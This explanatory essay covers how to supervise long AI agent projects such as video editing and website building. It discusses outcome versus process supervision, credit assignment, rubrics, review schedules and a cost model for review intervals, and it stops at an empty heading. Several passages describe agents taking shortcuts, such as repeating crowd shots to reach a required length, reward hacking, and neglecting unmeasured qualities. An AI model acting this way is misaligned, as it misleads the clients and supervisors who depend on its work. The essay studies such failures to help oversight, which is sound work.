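# Overseeing long AI agent projects that are judged only on the finished work

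## Why a verdict at the end tells a supervisor so little

An AI agent is an AI model that works over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a browser or design software. Agents now build websites, model objects in 3D and edit videos, and one project can take hours. The simplest way to supervise such a project is to wait for the finished work and say whether it is good. The client cares most about that verdict, but it does little to help a supervisor find out what went wrong or what to change next time.

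A university might hand over raw footage of its club fair and ask for a three-minute promotional video that shows the crowd arriving, a few clubs at their stalls and students signing up, and that ends warmly. *Crayotter* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source video editing system of the same name, and its test cases include a campus club fair. The system first gathers footage and checks whether it covers the requested scenes. It then writes a plan that matches each moment of the story to a source clip, with start and end times. Once the plan is written, it cuts and joins the clips, adds transitions, narration and subtitles, balances the sound and exports the film.

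A run (machine-learning researchers also say rollout) is one complete attempt of this kind, from the brief to the delivered video. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs during the run. An artifact is anything the agent produces and leaves behind, finished or partial, such as the plan, the half-built timeline, a test render or the exported film. A supervisor who wants to see some of these before the end can set a review point, a planned moment when a person or another model inspects the work and decides how the run should continue.

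Judging or rewarding only the finished result is outcome supervision. Judging or rewarding the steps taken on the way to it is process supervision.

### Late, subjective and bundled

Suppose the client watches the club-fair video and says it is dull.

By the time anyone complains about the finished video, the agent may have picked a weak interview near the start of the run and built on it. Crayotter writes its narration from the joined-up video, not from the original clips, so the weak interview already has its own line of script and subtitles, and replacing it means redoing those too. In a second paper titled *Crayotter*, on training such an agent, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that pacing, continuity and style become visible only after rendering, "many decisions after their causes".

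The complaint is also subjective. Another client might call the same film calm. Yan and colleagues had Crayotter's videos for 23 themes rated on a five-point scale. Three people gave them an average of 3.40, while the AI model GPT-5.4, using the same criteria, gave them 2.39. The ratings were not arbitrary, since the people's averaged scores were fairly reliable (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the people and the model ranked the four editing systems in the same overall order. But there is no correct answer that could settle whether the work deserves a 3.4 or a 2.4. When judges sort work into categories such as "accept" and "reject", researchers often report their agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

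Finally, "dull" could refer to any or all of the choice of clips, their order, the length of each shot, the script and the music, and the word alone doesn't show which are at fault.

These difficulties often occur together, but not always, and they call for different remedies. When a program fails its only test after six hours of work, the feedback is late and bundles many decisions together, but it isn't subjective. A client who picks between two colours for one button makes a subjective choice, but the feedback is immediate and concerns a single decision. Reviewing earlier shortens the delay but doesn't settle questions of taste. Comparing two edits of the same footage does help with taste, since people can often say which of two films they prefer even when they couldn't defend a score for either. Yan and colleagues use this kind of comparison for training, holding the request, the footage,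 the target length and the other constraints fixed. The preference still applies to the whole film, though, so it doesn't show which decisions led to it.

### What one bit can settle

A verdict on whether A or B is better gives the supervisor at most one bit of information on average. In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The verdict gives less if the supervisor could partly predict it. If A was already 90% likely to win, the average is about 0.47 bits.

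A client's preference between two finished films gives at most one bit of information, while Crayotter logged an average of 221 observable events per run, and a comparison covers two runs. Marking each event in just one run as good or bad would take 221 bits, though many events are routine, such as cutting a clip at the time the plan already gives. Even if only twenty events were real choices, each either good or bad, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations, and one bit can at best halve that number. If exactly one event spoiled the film, picking it out of 221 would take at least eight yes-or-no answers, and eight would be enough only if each question split the remaining events about in half. A preference between two complete films doesn't divide the events that evenly.

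Richer verdicts help somewhat. A full ranking of four edits carries up to 4.6 bits, and a score from 0 to 100 carries up to 6.7. Five separate ratings on a five-point scale, as used in the Crayotter evaluation, carry up to 11.6. Disagreement or carelessness among the judges reduces these amounts. The ratings also describe qualities of the film, such as smoothness, rather than moments in the run.

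A written remark can be much more informative than a bare verdict, which carries at most one bit. If a viewer writes "The second interview drags," an editor can trace the problem to a particular clip and the decision behind it. However, bare verdicts are the easiest kind of feedback to collect in bulk.

### One score for every step

Bundled feedback does more damage when the verdict also trains the model. In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes the actions behind high scores more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The comparison yields an advantage, which is how much better an action or a run did than the average expected from the same starting point. If four edits of the club fair score 80, 60, 50 and 50, the average is 60.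 The best edit has an advantage of +20 and the two weakest have −10 each. (In practice the method also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.)

GRPO then ordinarily gives every action in a run the same advantage, as Yan and colleagues note. If the agent in the run that scored 80 wasted a long stretch trying to rescue a damaged clip, training makes that more likely too. If one of the runs that scored 50 had the best opening shot of the four but a clumsy ending, training makes that opening less likely. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes both faults in agents that work through long tasks, where training reinforces weak or redundant actions in successful runs and discourages useful actions in failed ones.

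*FC-SWE* (2026) trains coding agents that get another attempt after an automatic check rejects their first patch. If the final result counted for both attempts, the rejected patch would get full credit because a later one worked. The method therefore keeps a separate result for each attempt.

Mistaken turns within a single run are harder to separate. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents for remote-sensing work such as analysing satellite images, addresses successful runs that contain mistakes. A run that succeeds after much trial and error can rank below smoother successes, and training then punishes the turns in which the agent recovered. The method sets the advantage to zero for those turns, and for mistaken turns in runs that did better than average. However, it relies on error feedback from the environment to find mistakes, so it would miss a dull shot, which raises no error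 message.

All of these are attempts at credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier decision contributed to the final result. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks. In every area, from planning to evaluation, it found that signals based only on the outcome become uninformative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by building signals for individual steps. A single annotator sorted the papers, largely by rules, so the survey is better evidence of where the field is heading than of how much information an outcome loses with each added step.

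One run gives misleading credit, but over many runs a good opening should turn up in good films more often than in bad ones, and the errors should partly cancel. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone can suffice for agents on long interactive tasks. In its setting, each run is judged by a hidden suite of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on what a program does. The suite can also give partial credit by reporting the fraction of tests passed. Because these tests are cheap and automatic, the trainer can score a great many runs. But a client won't watch thousands of films of a club fair, and a supervisor with only one run of one project can't average out the errors.

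### Why mathematics and code are easier to supervise

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with "a checkable completion criterion". Fixing a reported software bug fits this definition well, but making a club fair look like fun does not. Much of the difference between technical and creative projects comes from whether completion can be checked.

In formal mathematics, a computer can check each step of an argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a language that a computer can verify. A run that long is much less of a problem in formal mathematics, because a lemma that passes the checker at hour five still holds at hour thirty. Tested code works similarly, though less strictly. A supervisor can run the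 tests on a half-finished program and learn which parts already work.

An editing agent gets some feedback of this sort too. The environment Yan and colleagues use for training can automatically check whether a tool call worked, the film is the right length, the export succeeded and the agent has covered each stage of the edit. A run can pass all these checks and still produce a bad film, because they don't test whether the agent chose the right interview or whether the middle minute holds anyone's attention.

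The contrast is one of degree, since software also involves judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work holistically instead of by algorithm (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Results from tested code therefore tend to overstate how well agents perform, even in software.

Easy checking also affects what agents become good at. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has recently sped up, mainly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that both fields are natural targets for reinforcement learning because the work can be checked automatically, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

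### How long and how well agents work in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR has drawn these tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can score.

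METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays press reports that the newest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well on work that depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

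Some observers doubt that the long horizons carry over even to ordinary technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is arguing for a position, and the two kinds of figures cover different tasks, but a gap this wide is still a good reason not to plan a design project around a benchmark horizon.

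OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a running time of about 40 minutes per task, in simulation, and a score of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. For video, the closest evidence is AgenticVBench, a set of 100 post-production tasks. The best system that Yan and colleagues list scored 38.4%. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents today may well do better. In professional research, though, newer models still fall short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

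### The supervisor's tasks

A supervisor should expect faults from agents at this level, and much of the work of finding them comes before the final verdict. It starts before the run, with the brief and a rubric, a written list of criteria with levels for scoring the work. Next the supervisor decides when and how often to review. At each review, a person or an evaluator, which is a separate AI agent that inspects and criticises the project agent's work, has to judge the unfinished work and anything the project agent reports about its own progress. How far to rely on human reviewers depends on how many faults they catch.

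Some faults look like successes, such as shortcuts, which make work appear to meet the brief without doing what it asks. For example, an agent might repeat the same crowd shots until the film reaches three minutes. A shortcut becomes reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting how the score is measured.

People or an AI judge (a model that scores or ranks finished work or trajectories) then give a verdict on the finished film. The supervisor traces that verdict back to the decisions behind it, and anyone who trains the agent has to choose whether to reward results, steps or both. Rewarding steps at scale usually means building a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps of a run. If that model scores weak interviews highly, the agent will learn to favor them.

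## Writing the brief and the criteria before the run

A client who asks for "a good design" gives a supervisor nothing to check halfway through a run, and two people could easily reach opposite verdicts on the finished work. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, suggests checking a task's wording by asking whether two experts, working separately, would agree on whether the result passes. "A good design" fails this test. The experts would be much more likely to agree on whether "a visitor with a phone can find the opening hours from the home page", and they could settle a disagreement by asking someone to try it.

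A supervisor can turn a vague aim into a checkable one by continuing to ask what would go wrong if the design were bad, and what people would see when it did. The client won't have mentioned every requirement this reveals. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither.

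Some criteria will still depend on taste. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, built its tests around three demands that Anthropic's guide lists as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". Software can do much of the checking for whether the agent broke anything. How easily anyone can check that it did what the user asked depends on how clear the request was, and deciding whether it did the work well still takes judgement. Descript's product team wrote criteria for AI judges to apply, and people periodically check the judges' scores.

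### Criteria for the product and for the procedure

Criteria can cover what the agent delivers (product criteria), such as whether the text is legible, or how it worked (procedural criteria), such as whether it looked at the whole design before writing code. Design teachers use both. The rubrics in *CreBench* (2025) score a student's idea, process and product separately. Divergence (exploring different options) falls under process, and manufacturability falls under product.

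Procedural criteria are easy to write too vaguely. "The agent planned carefully" leaves each judge to decide what careful planning looks like. "The agent created the token file before the components" is better because a judge can check the trajectory for that event.

A design token is a named design decision, such as a colour or a type size, that a team stores once and reuses everywhere. Design tokens are unrelated to the tokens, or fragments of text, that a language model processes. The Design Tokens Community Group's *DTCG Glossary* gives "text-color-primary" and "font-size-title" as examples. A token file collects these decisions, and one token can refer to another, so the colour of body text might point to the black in the brand palette. The group's *Design Tokens specification reaches first stable version* (2025) announced a common file format that more than ten design tools and open-source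 projects support or are adopting.

The order matters because an agent that writes components (the buttons, menus and cards that make up its pages) before it has a token file has to type the colours into each one. When the client asks for a darker blue, the agent then has to find and change every copy. Other observable events include exporting all the images in the right formats, opening a preview of the page, and fixing something after looking at that preview.

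### Guides that direct the agent and score it

Gupta and Chandwani (2026) built *LH-Bench*, a test of long projects, around events like these. In 33 of its tasks, an agent receives a real design file from Figma, a program for designing screens, and has to build the working web pages. The designs range from one screen to more than 70. In the other tasks, which cover 183 chapters from 41 courses, the agent turns a folder of source documents into narrated videos, animations or slides and then revises them on request. Gupta and Chandwani tested three commercial agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), running models that newer ones have since surpassed.

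Experts wrote a workflow guide for each kind of work to direct the agent during the run, and the same workflow later supplies the criteria for scoring what the agent did. For the Figma tasks, four front-end engineers wrote the guide and the process rubrics. The guide instructs the agent to inspect the design before coding, build every screen instead of picking a few, and check a preview before major changes. For the courses, instructional designers divided the material into chapters and marked the source passages each chapter should be based on.

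Each process rubric has five levels. An agent earns a 3 for design tokens if its token file covers at least four of six style categories and the code uses the file. To earn a 4, it must also have created the file before the components, given the tokens meaningful names and left no hard-coded values in the code. Three AI judges from different companies (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2) read the record of each run and assign the levels. A separate AI judge compares screenshots of the finished pages with the original design, and another scores the course videos on criteria such as accuracy and whether the narration fits the pictures.

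All three agents scored worst on design tokens, averaging 2.88, 2.64 and 1.66 out of 5. Gemini CLI had the lowest of these averages but still averaged 3.73 for how its finished pages looked. A supervisor who judged only screenshots would have missed most of that weakness, and so would a client until they first asked for a new colour.

Gupta and Chandwani's main result is that AI judges agreed more, on average, when they used rubrics written by experts rather than by an AI model. Claude, GPT and Gemini scored the same 92 Figma runs with both sets. Average agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, was 0.46 with the eight AI-written rubrics and 0.60 with the four expert-written ones. (This version of kappa penalizes a 3 against a 4 less than a 1 against a 5.) Nearly all of the gain came from Gemini moving closer to the other two judges. Claude and GPT agreed about equally with both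 sets, at 0.63 and 0.64.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of expert authors, because the expert set also had half as many rubrics and defined each level by specific evidence in the record instead of general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". An AI model told to write four rubrics with observable levels might have done as well. Results for the individual expert rubrics give some support to the idea that observable evidence helps. Agreement was highest (0.67) for checking the build, where a judge can see whether the code compiled and whether the agent opened a preview, and lowest (0.34) for how the agent structured its components. Agreement among the AI judges doesn't make them right, though, since on single runs they agreed only weakly with a human expert.

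The number of levels also affects how many ties a judge reports. The judge of the course videos called 74 of 275 comparisons ties when it used three levels and 38 when it used five, close to the experts' 36.

Gupta and Chandwani tested whether the guides help the agents by rerunning three Figma tasks with a one-line description in place of the guide. This gave only seven pairs of runs. Process scores were 0.33 points higher on average with the guide, but Codex gained 0.87 and Gemini CLI only 0.05. Only two of the seven runs without a guide produced a site that the agent could publish. Gupta and Chandwani treat the result as only suggestive. The guide also tells the agent to do what the rubrics reward, so a higher process score may only show that the agent followed instructions, though that explains the publishing failures less well.

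### Criteria that help the agent correct itself

Criteria can also help during the run, if the agent can see from a failed check what to fix. LH-Bench's analysis of 96 Figma runs found 590 errors, of which the agents corrected 415 (70.3%). They did best when the feedback was like a compiler's, with the fault and its location identified. They corrected 47 of 51 syntax, type and build errors, and over 85% of each kind. They corrected only 17% of configuration errors, where the messages were vague.

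Gupta and Chandwani conclude that the quality of the feedback drives recovery. That is plausible, but the 17% is one recovery out of six errors, and a syntax error may be easier to fix than a bad configuration, however good the message. The conclusion also doesn't easily explain why Codex had the highest recovery rate of the three agents, at 74%, when it had no automatic hook to turn a failed preview into structured feedback and opened a preview in only 5 of 34 runs. However, only 21 of Codex's 34 runs reached publication, compared with all 30 of Gemini CLI's.

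All nine categories of error were technical, so the figures don't measure how well an agent recovers from a clumsy layout. Still, a supervisor loses nothing by writing criteria that give each failure a location and a measurement. "The text on the ticket button has a contrast of 3.1 to 1 and needs 4.5 to 1" gives an agent something to fix, unlike "Accessibility could be better."

### Who should write the criteria

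RubricBench isolates the effect of who wrote the rubric better than LH-Bench does. Zhang and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of answers and counted how often each judge picked the one that people preferred. They kept the judge and the procedure the same and changed only the source of the rubric. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 51.5% of the time with no rubric, 54.6% with one it wrote itself and 82.9% with one that people had written. Across seven judges, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with AI-written ones.

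Giving Gemini 3 Flash eight human-written criteria instead of two raised its score as a judge from 75.4% to 85.3%, whereas generating more AI-written rubrics barely helped. The AI-written criteria were more often both strict and unnecessary than the human ones (13.7% against 8.4%). Zhang and colleagues tested short answers to questions about code, science and everyday matters, chosen because they were hard to judge. Newer models may write better criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that models wrote poor rubrics unaided, and that showing them a few examples helped only modestly.

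An expert's first draft of a rubric needs testing too. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a rubric can fail. A criterion may unfairly demand something the task doesn't require. The rubric may leave out a difference that matters. A criterion may not distinguish between attempts because they all pass or all fail it, though a safety requirement can be worth keeping even if every attempt meets it. Or a judge may have no evidence for deciding whether a criterion is met.

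Their example is a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, and another enters the same numbers as fixed values. A rubric that checks only the totals scores them equally, although the fixed values will be wrong as soon as someone changes a sales figure. Comparing the two attempts side by side makes this gap in the rubric obvious, while rereading the rubric probably would not reveal it.

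RubricCraft automates this by collecting attempts, comparing them and revising the criteria. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the source spreadsheet alone. Much of that advantage may come from the method's more detailed prompt and its use of information from the correct solution. Revising a rubric after a single attempt didn't improve it. Attempts from three different model families exposed faults that the single attempt had missed. Reviewing agents audited 19 revisions and judged that 11 improved the rubric and 4 made it worse. A home page has no right answer to compare against, as spreadsheets do, but trying draft criteria on a few different rough attempts takes little effort in either case.

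### What detailed criteria can spoil

A detailed rubric can fail good work because its author had a different solution in mind. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a criterion as defective if it requires one tool, method or structure when others would satisfy the request. In one RubricBench case, a user asked for code to convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't feasible. The AI-written rubric required a particular software library and complete coverage. The judge using this rubric rejected an answer that acknowledged the problem and offered a workable subset, and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

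Experts also make this mistake. To score a 4 for checking the build in LH-Bench, an agent must preview the page and make at least one fix afterward. Read literally, this means an agent whose page was right the first time can't score a 4.

Criteria can also miss what matters most. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers to each task prepared at three levels of quality. When the lawyers chose the better of two answers, their choices closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.908 (1 would be a perfect match). When they scored answers against rubrics, the correlation was 0.150, although legal experts had written the rubrics and other experts had reviewed them. Comparing answers also took less than half as long as scoring them.

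That gap probably exaggerates the weakness of rubrics. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) points out that the three levels came from prompting a model to write better or worse, which changed every aspect of an answer at once, and that nobody had tested the rubrics on graded answers. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at catching those differences. Rubrics did help with essays in *iRULER* (2026), where an AI judge's total scores matched those of two writing tutors more closely with a rubric (a kappa of 0.88) than without one (0.76).

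*Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that any finite list of criteria is a problem for creative work. A rubric fixes the dimensions of quality in advance, but an original piece may be good in a way the rubric's author never thought of. If agents work towards the list, their designs could grow more alike. This seems likely enough, but the argument is about what a list leaves out, and it includes no measurements of whether the designs become more alike.

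Dropping criteria that judges can't apply consistently can improve agreement with human labels, but it leaves only the criteria that are easy to measure. When *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed the inconsistent criteria, agreement on JudgmentBench rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

### Why rewarding the measurable part can backfire

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed this problem for employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker will do a certain amount without a bonus and, up to that amount, is happy to split the time as the employer wishes. If the employer offers a bonus for the measured task, the worker moves all the time to it, because only that task earns extra money. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured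 task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

Suppose a builder will put ten hours into a kitchen for a flat fee. The homeowner can measure progress against the deadline but not care in the workmanship, and both matter. Let the value of the kitchen in dollars be

100 × √(hours spent on speed × hours spent on care).

With five hours on each, the kitchen is worth $500. The homeowner adds a bonus of $20 for every hour spent on speed. The builder works two extra hours to earn more and spends all twelve on speed. The kitchen's value falls to 100 × √(12 × 0), which is zero, and the homeowner owes $240 in bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this argument to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and painful. Such rewards are often included in commercial construction contracts, where the buyer can specify and monitor quality.

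Most jobs are less extreme. In a more general version of the model, if the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

value of that hour − (hours of unmeasured work it displaces × value of an unmeasured hour).

If an hour of measured work is worth $60 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth $80 an hour, the best bonus is $20. If it displaces three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero. But if it makes the unmeasured work easier and adds a quarter of an hour to it, the best bonus is $80.

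This theory describes people who work for pay, so it can't predict how much an AI agent will neglect. But a run has limited time and steps, and an agent that can see its criteria may spend them on what the criteria cover. Training on the criteria could strengthen this habit. Similarly, Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything, so the tests also need to include questions that don't require a search.

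Scores can also hide the neglect. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked Korean essays on 16 criteria, and the AI-written essays scored 18.35 points out of 100 higher than the students' essays. But students had the highest or joint highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least. Points for form and organisation outweighed the rest in the total.

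Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula suggests looking for criteria that, when met, also improve qualities that aren't measured. Requiring a token file is probably one of these, because the file makes it easier to experiment with the look of a site. Requiring a minimum number of sections on the home page is more likely to produce padding.

### Fixing the deliverables and leaving the route open

The usual reply to these objections is to specify what the agent must deliver and let it choose how to do the work. Anthropic's guide advises against checking that an agent took specific steps in a set order, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. In Anthropic's system for building long-running applications, the planner specifies the deliverables and leaves the implementation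 to another agent.

This deals with rigid procedures, but a criterion for the finished page can also rule out a good page. Conditional criteria help. *ReasModel* (2026) scores reports on open-ended mathematical modelling problems, using 282 requirements for 46 problems. If a problem allows several methods, a report isn't penalized for omitting the others, provided it carries out its chosen method correctly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, goes too far in claiming that a rubric has no anchor when a task lacks a single correct answer. ReasModel's problems have many acceptable answers, but a report that ignores the data supplied with the problem is still at fault.

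Many procedural criteria can be rewritten as requirements for the finished work. Instead of requiring the agent to create the design token file first, for example, the brief could require every colour in the finished site to come from that file, which a search of the code would confirm. However, the supervisor can check the procedural version in the first hour, when a missing file is easy to fix. A procedural criterion is worth keeping if it helps the supervisor catch a fault early, or if checking the finished work couldn't reveal the fault at all.

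### A brief for a museum website

Suppose a small maritime museum sends this brief: "We need a new website. People should be able to plan a visit easily, it should show off our collection, and it should feel like us." The museum also sends a logo, two brand colours, a price list and forty captioned photographs.

The supervisor asks the museum what is wrong with its current website. Visitors phone to ask about opening hours, one page still lists last year's prices, and some older visitors can't read the pale grey text. The supervisor uses these answers to turn the brief into five criteria.

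| Criterion | Evidence that would show it is met |
|---|---|
| A first-time visitor with a phone can find today's opening hours and the adult ticket price within 30 seconds. | Five people who don't know the museum try it, and screen recordings show at least four succeeding. |
| Every price, date and caption matches the museum's documents. | A list pairs each one with its source, and a member of staff checks the list against the site. |
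| Visitors can read all ordinary text and use every page without a mouse. | A report shows contrast of at least 4.5 to 1, and a recording shows someone completing a ticket purchase with the keyboard alone. |
| All colours and type sizes come from one token file, which the agent creates before the components. | The trajectory shows the order, a search finds no stray values in the code, and changing the main blue in the file changes it on every page. |
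| The site feels like this museum. | Two members of staff separately compare the new home page with the old one, choose the new one as the better portrait of the museum, and write down what on the page decided it. |

The museum chose the 30 seconds and the four out of five, and another client might choose differently. The contrast figure comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard. For the last criterion, the supervisor has staff judge "feels like us" as a whole, by comparing two pages instead of scoring one. If the answer is no, the agent can use their written reasons to revise its work.

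The criteria let the agent choose how to present the collection, such as on a map of the coast or along a timeline. A conditional line in the brief can cover both: if there is a map, each object appears where its caption places it, and if there is a timeline, the dates are in order.

Before the full run, the supervisor could ask two or three different models for a rough home page and apply the criteria to each. One draft might open with a huge photograph of a lifeboat, which the staff love, but put the opening hours behind a button that nobody finds. Another might list the hours at the top and pass the first four criteria without showing any objects from the collection. The museum asked for a site that shows off its collection, but none of those four criteria requires this. The supervisor can then add that requirement before an agent spends hours building a site that doesn't meet it.

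## Deciding when to review and how often

Once the agent starts building the museum's website, the supervisor has to decide when to review its work. The simplest schedule is a fixed interval, such as every two hours. The supervisor can instead review at milestones, such as when the agent finishes the token file or the home page. Another option is to require a review before each expensive or irreversible step, such as replacing the live site or emailing the museum's members. Warning signs can also trigger a review, such as when the agent rewrites the same page for the fourth time or spends half its budget before it has a home page. Or the supervisor can leave the agent alone until the end.

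Reviewing at fixed intervals limits how long a mistake can go unseen, but a review may come when a page is half built and hard to judge. Reviewing at milestones gives the reviewer something complete to look at, though an agent in trouble may take hours to reach one. Reviewing when warning signs appear focuses attention on runs that look troubled, but an agent can build the wrong thing without triggering any. Reviewing before publishing protects the public site but comes too late to prevent hours of wasted work. Most projects will need a mixture, and the right one depends partly on what the supervisor can judge.

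### What the supervisor can judge along the way

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) sorts work by whether the manager knows which steps lead to a good result and whether the manager can measure the result. It gives an example for each of the four combinations.

| | The manager can measure the result | The manager can't measure the result |
|---|---|---|
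| **The manager knows which steps work** | Apollo moon programme: watch the steps, measure the result, or both | Tin-can plant: watch the steps |
| **The manager doesn't know which steps work** | Women's fashion boutique: measure the result | Research laboratory: choose people carefully and rely on shared values |

In Ouchi's can plant example, a manager who sees every machine working properly knows the cans are good without looking at them. In his boutique example, nobody can write rules for buying dresses that will sell, but the shop can count each buyer's sales and see how far it had to mark down the leftovers. Managers of the Apollo programme could either watch the steps or measure the result, but Ouchi thought they should watch every step because even one failure was unacceptable. In a research laboratory, no set of rules produces a discovery, and it may take decades to tell whether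 one is valuable. Such organisations recruit people who have absorbed the right values through long training, and they keep up customs such as seminars and publication. Ouchi calls this clan control.

One website can contain all four kinds of work. Copying forty captions from the museum's documents is like making cans. If the supervisor can see that the agent copied each caption from the file, there is little need to read all forty. Moving the finished site to the museum's web address is like Apollo on a small scale. The steps are well known and the result is easy to see, but a failure leaves visitors with no website, so the review should come before the move. The ticket page is closer to the boutique. No rule guarantees that visitors will find the button, so the supervisor learns most by waiting until there is a page for visitors to try.

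"It should feel like us" is a requirement like those in the laboratory, but the agent, unlike Ouchi's scientists, hasn't spent years absorbing the taste of the place it works for. The supervisor can pick a model whose earlier designs the museum's staff liked, and can show drafts to staff who do have that taste. Ouchi warns that clan control is slow to correct itself and can drift a long way before anyone notices, which is a reason to show the staff something early, even though they can't score it.

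Ouchi also expected close monitoring to alienate employees, who would then do only what the rules require and need even more monitoring. There is little reason to expect an agent to react this way, so the main drawbacks of a review are the time it takes the reviewer and any pause in the work.

### How long to leave between reviews

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows the tradeoff between spending time on reviews and discovering problems late. Suppose each review takes *c* hours, the agent goes off course once every *M* hours on average, and a review catches the problem with probability *p*. Suppose also that the agent loses all the work it does between going off course and the review that catches it. If the supervisor reviews every *T* hours, reviewing takes *c/T* hours per hour of the run.

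On average, a wrong turn comes halfway between two reviews, so the agent has wasted *T*/2 hours by the next one. If that review misses the problem, the agent wastes another *T* hours. Catching a problem takes 1/*p* reviews on average, which means 1/*p* − 1 extra intervals. The expected loss from one wrong turn is therefore

T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2).

There are 1/*M* wrong turns per hour, so the total cost per hour is

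c/T + (T/M)(1/p − 1/2).

Lengthening the interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(cM / (1/p − 1/2)).

If a review takes 15 minutes (*c* = 0.25) and the agent goes off course every ten hours, a reviewer who catches every problem should check the work about every 2.2 hours, and one who catches half of them should check about every 1.3 hours.

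| Hours between reviews | Cost per hour if reviews catch every problem | Cost per hour if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 minutes | 24.0 minutes |
| 2 | 13.5 minutes | 25.5 minutes |
| 4 | 15.8 minutes | 39.8 minutes |

For the perfect reviewer, the exact interval hardly matters. Waiting four hours instead of 2.2 adds only about two minutes of overhead per hour. This tolerance helps because few supervisors will know *M* precisely. Because of the square root, the best interval only doubles if a new model goes off course a quarter as often.

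A less reliable reviewer should review more often, because each missed fault lets the agent continue for another whole interval. But the formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the problem. An AI evaluator that can't judge pacing will overlook a slow film at the hour-two review and again at hour four. In that case the supervisor needs a different reviewer, because extra reviews by the same one won't help.

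The model also counts an hour of the reviewer's time as equal to an hour of the agent's. If the reviewer's hour is worth ten of the agent's, *c* rises to 2.5 and the best interval for a perfect reviewer rises to about 7.1 hours. (The formula becomes less reliable as the interval approaches *M*, because it may count a second wrong turn as a new loss when the first has already spoiled the work.)

Assuming that an error wastes all the work done since makes more sense for a program built on a faulty database than for a film. Replacing the weak interview in the club-fair video, for example, leaves the closing shot intact. If the agent has to redo only a quarter of the work since the error, the perfect reviewer's interval doubles to about 4.5 hours.

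Creative work causes a deeper problem, since people may disagree about whether it has gone off course. A bold layout can look wrong at hour two but right at hour six, once the photographs are in place. If the reviewer stops it at hour two, the project loses something good. The model has no term for that loss, or for what a client learns from rejecting a draft. It also spreads wrong turns evenly over the run, although an early choice of structure or style affects almost everything the agent does afterwards.

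### What happened when people checked earlier

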